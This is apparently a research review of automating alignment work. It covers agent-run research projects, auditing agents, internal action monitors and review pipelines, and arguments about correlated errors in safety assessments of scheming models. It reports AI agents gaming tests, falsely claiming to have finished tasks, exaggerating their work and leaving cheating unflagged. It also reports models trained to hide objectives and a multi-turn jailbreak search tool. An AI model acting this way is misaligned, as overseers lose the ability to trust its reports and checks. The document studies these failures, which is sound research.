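Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can work towards without gaming them. In these studies, people designed the measures, which took considerable effort and several repairs. Current models may not be ready to do this themselves, since METR found none of their evaluation designs useful in its November tests.

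## Whole projects and everyday research work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says that designing benchmarks and other measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. He can easily imagine companies automating the rest of the research but not this part.

### What an open-ended project adds

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching. She has to decide what counts as bad behaviour, how to make the model believe it is unwatched, and what result would convince her. If the prompts in her "unwatched" conversations are also longer, the length might explain any difference she finds. She has to notice this herself, because the experiment will still run and produce a number.

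Interpreting the result takes judgement too. Suppose the model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations and 10% of unwatched ones. With 30 conversations of each kind, she would expect one or two cases against three, which looks like no difference. She would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. After the small experiment she should run a bigger one, but she could easily drop the idea or wrongly report that there is no effect. She also has to decide when to stop, without a leaderboard to help her judge whether another week of work would improve the result.

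### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents a central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups as they would a conference submission.

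The first question was an alignment question from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. A model's persona, meaning its stable pattern of behaviour, affects how likely it is to cheat on a task or take unauthorised actions. Training a model to be more cheerful, for example, changes its parameters, and researchers can treat that change as a direction in a space of traits. The agent had to find out whether people can use such directions to break personas down and control them. It needed a method for shifting traits, evidence on whether traits combine independently, and a test on a behaviour it hadn't trained.

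The second question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Given labelled examples, such as patients with known diagnoses, it labels new cases without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy may fall without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes harmlessly, and that uses something specific to this type of model.

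Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on model use, further credits for processors, its own virtual machine and access to the web. Each could use three outside AI review tools and delegate work to subagents, one of which reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents five days, then extended this to six. The team repaired a bug in the harness and asked both agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable, but gave no help with the research.

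The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1.

### How the projects went wrong

In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that this might be circular, because a model trained on text full of cheerful words will use more of them whether or not anything else about it has changed. The agent later compared its method with a rival that adjusts a model's internal activity instead of its parameters. When both methods had equal training budgets, the agent's main claim no longer held.

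In the TabPFN project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small or artificial tests. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed direction again. It wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals contain no useful warning signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought it added almost nothing to published methods.

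Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents began with their most ambitious idea, gave it a weak test and dropped it, then did the same with the next, so each project ended with one of its least interesting ideas.

The agents received plenty of criticism, but it didn't help much. Over about fifteen rounds, their own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

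Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. Their data can't confirm this, because both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use, and one declared its work finished seven hours early. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

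However, the agents did all the engineering without help, except for the bug in the harness. They repaired broken processor set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case.

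Training a model on harmful answers to one narrow kind of question can make it behave badly in general. The personas agent also found that a model trained only on the style of such answers picked up the style without giving very harmful advice. This interested Africa, who knew of no public paper with the finding. If it holds up, it is a small result in alignment research that the agent produced autonomously, though the paper containing it failed.

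### How much two cases can show

A poor harness might have held the agents back, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find and use a real dataset in which the data had shifted. But its experiments were again too small, and it again reported a negative result with no new contribution.

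Two questions are still very few, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew a model had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the study. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Every run also had to end in a paper, even if the agent had nothing worth reporting.

The study shows that agents given six days couldn't match months of expert work by the original authors, but it didn't compare them with a good researcher given the same six days. More time alone would probably not have fixed the papers, since the worst faults were in reasoning and the Opus agents left much of their money unspent. A stronger model might have done better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and several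 newer models have come out since.

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors made predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The co-authors somewhat overestimated the agents' research ability, but their larger mistake was underestimating the agents' engineering ability.

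### Model-written papers that passed review

AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Sakana's staff had chosen the three from a larger number and thought none of them was good enough for the main conference. The paper that passed reported a negative result and contained citation errors.

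Workshops are much easier to get into than main conferences, and Sakana put the usual workshop acceptance rate at 60% to 70%. At 60%, three typical submissions would average 1.8 acceptances and have a 94% chance of at least one, so one acceptance out of three is no better than ordinary human papers would achieve.

The start-up Intology reported a stronger result the same year. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi for the main proceedings. The paper presents Tempest, a program that searches for a series of messages that will get a model to comply with a harmful request. This is safety research, and developers can use such a program to find weaknesses before release. The task also has a built-in measure of success, because a judge can check whether each attack worked. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript,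 review it internally and answer the reviewers, so the paper counts as an assisted result.

Acceptance is weak evidence of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance, at least one of 20 would be accepted 88% of the time. Conference reviewers may have only a few hours for each paper, while Africa and Nguyen had worked on the same questions for months.

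### Agents that audit other models

Most of what models do for alignment researchers is more routine than writing a paper. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes, current models can write the code for an experiment from a description, with some supervision. They also search for bad behaviour in other models, which used to take people weeks of conversation and reading.

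Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used for their audits, automates much of this search. Anthropic released it as open source in October 2025. A researcher briefly describes a situation, and the auditor model fills in the details, plays the user and simulates any software tools. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing even when it was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. People still choose the situations, read the most worrying transcripts and decide whether the behaviour matters.

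Nobody can calculate how often Petri is right about an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of that model's faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether an auditor finds it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed.

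In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave this problem to an agent with similar tools. The agent identified the objective in 13% of single investigations, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of short conversations in parallel, found seven of the ten behaviours planted in other models.

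These agents are more useful for raising suspicions than for removing them. A researcher can check a suspicion by repeating the conversation that led to it, but a clean report is much less informative. If half of all models had a hidden objective and an agent found 42% of them without any false alarms, a clean report would lower the chance of a hidden objective only from 50% to 37%.

Better auditing tools don't always help an agent find hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours that the models don't admit to when asked. Some tools that exposed these behaviours well on their own gave an agent little help, because it used them too rarely or couldn't separate the evidence from noise. The agents in the 2025 study are out of date, and stronger models may find much more. Faults that arise by accident may be harder or easier to find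 than planted ones, so even a perfect score on planted faults would leave some doubt about whether an agent could find accidental ones.

Anthropic also uses models to monitor its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out, and that month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person, so staff depend on models to choose which transcripts they read. The counts don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

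### Agents that explain a network's parts

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the components of a neural network do. Large models have too many components for people to examine individually, so this work suits automation. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron had responded to each word, and proposed an explanation, such as "responds to years". It then used that explanation to predict the neuron's responses to other text. Bills and colleagues scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real responses.

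Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Most scored poorly. One reason may be that many neurons have several unrelated functions, so no short description fits them.

A high score can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron responds to most years but also to prices, which are rare in the test passages. An explanation that mentions only years would score well and still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) looked for mistakes like this and also tested whether changing a neuron's activity affected how the model handled the concept the neuron supposedly represented. Even the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such effect.

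Later systems run experiments instead of writing a description from fixed examples. MAIA, which researchers at MIT built in 2024, studies networks that process images. It forms a hypothesis about a neuron, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises the hypothesis when the neuron responds unexpectedly. Its descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour about as well as human experts' descriptions did. These results come from old models and probably understate what agents can do now. But people still have to decide whether predicting a component's responses amounts to understanding it, and what they would do differently with the explanation.

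### The laboratories' own measures

Companies can see much more everyday research than outsiders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published measures of it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the questions.

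OpenAI used a model to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the previous six months, however, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents had succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help.

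In mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Researchers used them mostly for coding, technical help and monitoring training runs, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. One team stopped holding drop-in sessions for colleagues with technical problems because agents now help with those problems. OpenAI also reports more experiments per researcher, but acknowledges that its computing power has grown too. None of these figures separates alignment work from capability work.

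Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers a broader range of tasks, with an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, the model does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

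Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and worked at AL3 or above in more than 90%. It did not reach AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude therefore rated its own contribution, although it had company records to work from.

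Anthropic's index doesn't show whether Claude led a larger share of alignment work or of capability work. The company did report that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven work. At least in that week, Anthropic wasn't automating only capability research. But safety covers more than alignment, and the company notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so neither percentage measures effort.

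### Whether progress has sped up

More automated work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

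An outside assessment in November gave a higher estimate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That estimate included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic's own estimate, which left out the newest of these, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

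METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. Staff said that models mostly assisted them and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism but said that publishing the details could help others go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

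The system card's finding is therefore already in doubt, though METR's evidence doesn't firmly establish a doubling either. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

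METR's figure measures how fast capabilities improve on well-defined tasks. Neither METR nor Anthropic has a comparable figure for alignment, so this evidence doesn't show whether alignment research has kept up.

### Felt and measured speed

People who use models every day report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

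The second reason can account for much of the difference. If models speed up 55% of the work on a project twelvefold and leave the other 45% unchanged, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of its original time. Someone who mainly writes code may feel 12 times as fast, even though training runs, reviews and decisions take as long as before. Even if models did that 55% instantly, the project would be only about 2.2 times as fast.

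People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but people may still overestimate the benefit. A later round was harder to run because some programmers no longer wanted to do any of their tasks without AI. If the keenest users don't take part, a trial will probably underestimate the benefit.

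Anthropic's more formal surveys have similar problems. According to The Decoder, the median estimate in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees was a fourfold productivity gain, and the company thought the true figure was lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also concedes that an eightfold rise in the amount of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

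Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial with alignment researchers. The closest evidence is Leike's report that Claude Code writes almost all of his team's research code, but this doesn't show how much sooner the team finishes a study or whether the study is better.

In a trial, researchers could list the tasks they planned to do over several months, such as building an audit, analysing transcripts or drafting an experimental design, and let chance decide which ones they did with a model. They would record all their time, including time spent checking the model's work. Other experts would grade the results without knowing which ones involved a model. These experts would probably agree about whether an audit ran correctly. But if they agreed about experimental designs as rarely as the TASTE researchers first agreed about proposals, the trial could measure how much time the model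 saved on a design but not whether the design was good.

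## Checking what models produce

A researcher who gets an experimental design from a model in an hour instead of a week saves time only if the design is good. Suppose a model gives her 100 results, of which 70 are right. Each right result saves her a week, and each wrong one she builds on sets her back three. If she accepts them all, she saves 70 weeks and loses 90. A check that catches 80% of the errors leaves six, which set her back 18 weeks, so she ends up 52 weeks ahead before counting the time spent checking. If each check takes half a week, checking all 100 results takes 50 weeks, and she ends up only two weeks ahead. The time she saves therefore depends on how many errors the check misses and how long checking takes.

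### Four ways to check a result

| Check | Main cost | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Writing the statement and every step in a formal language | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended, or assumptions that don't fit real systems |
| Replication | Running the experiment again, which can take minutes or months | A bad measure or design, which gives the same wrong answer every time |
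| Expert reading | Hours or weeks of scarce people's time | Errors that look right to experts, and problems that the write-up leaves out |
| Review by another model | A small amount of computing | Errors that look right to both models, and misleading descriptions of the work |

Formal verification misses the least, but it applies only to mathematics, and most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts appeared without it.

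Suppose instead that an agent reports a training method that makes a model less deceptive. Repeating the training with new random seeds would show whether the result was due to chance. Rerunning the agent's code would repeat any bugs in it, so to catch them a second team would have to rewrite the code from the description, which takes much more work. But even a successful replication wouldn't show that the benchmark measures deception. An expert might notice that the trained model has only learned to give vaguer answers, though the experiments on persuasion suggest that a fluent write-up can mislead experts too.

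A model can check an agent's write-up against its code in minutes. At the rates in Chen and colleagues' study, an hour of an expert's time cost as much as 37 hours of an agent's. No other check on experiments is cheap enough to keep up with agents that produce hundreds of results a week, so much depends on how good model reviewers are.

### Greenblatt's account of Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Ryan Greenblatt describes running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large programming and research tasks, with heavy use of model reviewers, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). In his experience, the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

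In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which would let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add any way to interrupt the program, and it did no testing. The existing tests still passed, because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

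He saw the same thing in a small research project that involved reproducing a published result about language models. Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts, usually the harder ones that a program couldn't easily check, and didn't mention it. He thought the models barely tried on conceptual and writing tasks.

Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete but cheated more, perhaps because Greenblatt had started giving it harder tasks. On some kinds of task, it cheated well over half the time. Once, he had several agents try to improve a score and asked another model to merge their approaches. One approach scored much better because it blatantly cheated. The merging model described the approaches without flagging the cheating, and Greenblatt wasted time having it tune the result. When he asked whether there had been any cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

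A separate copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he told it to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups. On harder work, Greenblatt kept running into four problems:

- When an agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a much less critical review.
- Misleading write-ups convinced reviewers that work had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
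- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he didn't tell them what kind to look for.
- A reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

He tried to make the agents more thorough by letting them stop only after they had written that a checklist was complete, but they sometimes wrote this when it was false. It helped more to split the work into smaller tasks and have a new agent do whatever the last one had missed. He estimates that measures designed for a specific problem solved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another, but he had to design them himself. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if the agents had already used reviews to guide their work. This suggests that agents can learn to satisfy reviewers in general, including ones that haven't reviewed their work before.

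Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If a grader can't tell a finished task from one that only looks finished, training rewards both equally, and making a task look finished usually takes less effort than finishing it. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work.

### How far the account generalises

Greenblatt is one expert reporting his own experience and what other people told him, and he gives few counts. He also says his usage is unusual because he often gives models very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and lets groups of agents work on them for a long time without supervision. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see these problems much less often. It is also unclear how many of the failures reflect a lack of ability, since a model may leave out a requirement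 because it misunderstood it.

In the LessWrong discussion of Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" thought the post ignored some good news. A few years ago, many people expected models this capable to scheme against their developers or strategically cover up their mistakes. The employee thinks current models do neither, and generally admit mistakes when asked. The faults Greenblatt describes seem to come from learned habits, which are easier to detect than a hidden plan.

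The employee disputed none of Greenblatt's specific claims and now thinks these faults are more common than they had believed. They also said that current models aren't aligned enough to automate alignment research. Greenblatt agreed with much of the comment but thought the good news should change people's views only a little, because he had already put the probability of scheming at roughly 2% for models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. He had wrongly expected companies to find obvious cheating easy to train away.

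The two disagree more about how worrying the models' faults are than about how useful the models are. When checking research, asking a model directly whether it finished or cheated often gets a true answer, but the researcher has to think to ask.

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main limits on usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He still thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on work that experts often disagree about, which includes much of alignment theory.

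### Evidence from newer models

Developers test for such faults with impossible coding tasks. A model can't complete one honestly, so any claim to have finished is false and nobody has to judge how good the work is. According to developers' reports quoted by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Greenblatt cites a cheating rate of about 20% for Claude Mythos Preview, even with clear instructions not to cheat. These figures don't show which model is most honest, because the tests differed. They also may not apply to ordinary tasks, which give a model less reason to cheat.

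Anthropic described Mythos Preview in a risk report as apparently its best-aligned release yet, but added that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Greenblatt suspects that comparisons like this make new models look better than they are. The faults mostly appear near the limit of a model's abilities, so a more capable model will show fewer of them on a fixed set of tasks, even though it might show just as many on tasks that are equally hard for it.

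Later results are mixed. In June, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model on the same harness. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in two studies of research work. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in only 2.4% of its attempts to fix alignment failures, although those agents had a clear score to aim for and monitors reading their code. Kirgis and colleagues used open-ended projects, which were closer to Greenblatt's conditions, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The model reviewers in those projects gave serious flaws no more weight than trivial ones, which is a different weakness from the ones Greenblatt describes.

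None of this settles Greenblatt's forecast, which runs until April 2027. A fair test would apply his way of working to a current model, using tasks that are hard for that model.

### Errors that nobody finds

Greenblatt could find the faults in his examples by asking a question or running the code. Bowkis and colleagues focus on errors that such checks miss, and they assume that no agent is scheming. In the plan they criticise, each generation of agents helps people study the next one. The research ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the agent and uses it to help assess its successor. Their argument that such an assessment could be badly wrong has four main premises.

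Researchers have to judge alignment through proxies, because they can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. They can test its honesty in artificial situations, examine its internal activity, or study weaker models with deliberately planted faults. Someone then has to decide how far these results apply to the real system.

The second premise is that people are systematically bad at some of these judgements. If developers train agents on flawed judgements, the agents will learn the flaws. People can't avoid this just by checking the parts that obviously need judgement, because tasks that seem well defined, such as searching another model for bad behaviour, need it too. As a commenter on *Alignment is not solved* pointed out, such decisions occur throughout the research process, and checking them all twice is impractical.

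Bowkis and colleagues' third premise is that the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They reject 110 errors and miss 90. After the developer trains the model on the reviewers' decisions, it makes only ten obvious errors but still 100 subtle ones. Now the reviewers reject 29 and miss 81. The model seems much more reliable because they see nearly three-quarters fewer errors, but only a tenth fewer get through.

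Models may also make errors that no human researcher would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the experiment to the model under test. A reviewer who knows about this problem can easily fix it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the model under test could work out what the experiment is about from details that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

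### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The fourth premise is that agents' mistakes will be more correlated than different people's, because copies of a model have the same parameters and training data. This matters whenever one model reviews another's work.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If each reviewer misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

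p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%, of all errors. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of the errors that the first one missed, instead of the 80% she would catch if their misses were independent. A worse reviewer whose misses were independent of the first's could be more useful: if she missed 40% of errors, only 8% would get past both reviewers.

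Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. If about 11% of errors look right to every such reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses 10% of the rest, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5. Two reviewers together would miss about 12% of errors, and a hundred would still miss about 11%. Researchers could estimate how much reviewers' misses overlap by planting errors, if these resembled the ones that models make by themselves.

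Human reviewers also share blind spots, so their misses are correlated too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' misses are probably more correlated, but they don't measure the difference. It probably varies with the kind of error. For example, two copies of a model may both catch an arithmetic slip but both accept the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

### How correct studies can mislead

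Correlation between studies can also undermine a safety assessment, even when every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same framework for understanding how models behave, but the people combining the results don't account for this.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and would pass all ten tests if it isn't. Suppose also that the framework has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If it is wrong, the tests can't detect scheming, and a scheming model would pass them all. Each paper therefore correctly reports a 55% chance that a scheming model would pass its test, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

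The model passes all ten. Someone who treats the papers as independent calculates that a scheming model has a 0.55^10 chance of passing all ten, or about 0.25%, and concludes that the chance of scheming is also about 0.25%. The correct probability of a scheming model passing is 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 10%, which makes the chance of scheming about 9%. This is 36 times the first estimate, although none of the papers contains a mistake.

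Ninety more successful tests based on the same framework would leave the chance of scheming at about 9%. One more successful test that didn't depend on the framework would reduce it to about 5%, assuming a scheming model would pass that test half the time. Agents can produce similar studies with very little effort, so an assessment could cite a great deal of evidence and still depend on a single assumption.

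Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others may be unknown, or may appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, for example, every study that assumed it couldn't might become invalid at once. Assessors could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but they would then have to trust whoever chose those papers, possibly an AI agent. Safety engineers in other fields draw networks of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could help. But such a network can include only the dependencies that somebody has recognised.

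### Replies to the argument

One reply is that human research has the same faults. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and cite the nineteenth-century belief in the aether as an example of a long-lived mistake. The remaining dispute is whether automation makes errors harder to find. They give plausible reasons to think so, but no measurements. Agents even have an advantage, because a harness can record every experiment they run, while people often forget or discard failed attempts. Still, if people are as unreliable as agents, human alignment research could also produce a false assessment. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment researchers, whether human or AI, may have no safe way to get such feedback.

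Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argued that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. Help from another model was useful for some transcripts, but only because they were long, not because the model's actions were beyond human understanding. He expects this to change once models are smarter than their overseers.

It also covers only part of the premise, because Hubinger was discussing whether people can tell that a model has behaved badly. A reviewer can understand every step of an experiment and still misjudge what it implies about a more capable system. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, understood one another's papers on the aether but wrongly believed that it existed.

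Hubinger hopes that interpretability will eventually provide a check that doesn't depend on understanding a model's outputs. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test, but he sees no clear reason why it would be better at doing so without thinking about the test. Researchers could practise on models with planted faults, where they know what they should find. However, signals inside a model are also proxies, and someone has to interpret them.

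Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", he argues that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because alignment is their own field. Like Hubinger, he thinks people can supervise the work at this stage. He also thinks a human-level researcher is enough, because it could work out how to align its successors if people could have done so themselves.

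He also tries to reduce how much depends on hard judgements. He says that decisions based on research taste take up a very small part of his team's time, and that agents with poor taste could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. A team might choose the wrong measure in ten minutes and make a month of otherwise correct work useless. Replication would not reveal that mistake, although it would expose lucky results.

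Leike says that Claude now does most of the reading of the models' transcripts. This saves a lot of time, and people can still check a sample. But his argument requires people to check enough of the work themselves to notice when Claude's reading is wrong.

Chen and colleagues avoid the hardest judgements by choosing problems for which they can use a benchmark to decide whether a method works. The second premise largely doesn't apply to these problems, since nobody has to judge whether a proposal sounds promising. The first premise still applies, because a benchmark is a proxy. Their best method for reducing deception did much better on the benchmarks than in the audit, which is a good argument for using several kinds of check, although the audit was also a proxy.

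### Training models for work that is hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise work reliably before people depend on it. Training agents on human approval would teach them the reviewers' mistakes. Developers could instead train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the ability carries over, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can check.

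Under the first approach, for example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the agent will learn to accurately predict something other than honesty. Developers couldn't easily tell, because they don't know how to grade the new designs. Models already write good ordinary prose, but Bowkis and colleagues consider this weak evidence that judgement carries over to tasks that are hard to grade, since people can grade such prose reliably during training.

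Breaking the judgement into parts raises other problems. Experts may also disagree about a single part of a safety assessment, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to the next model. The method can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the answers would then be probabilities that depend on one another, and methods such as debate don't yet have a good way to combine them. This criticism carries some weight because Irving, one of the paper's authors, helped to invent debate.

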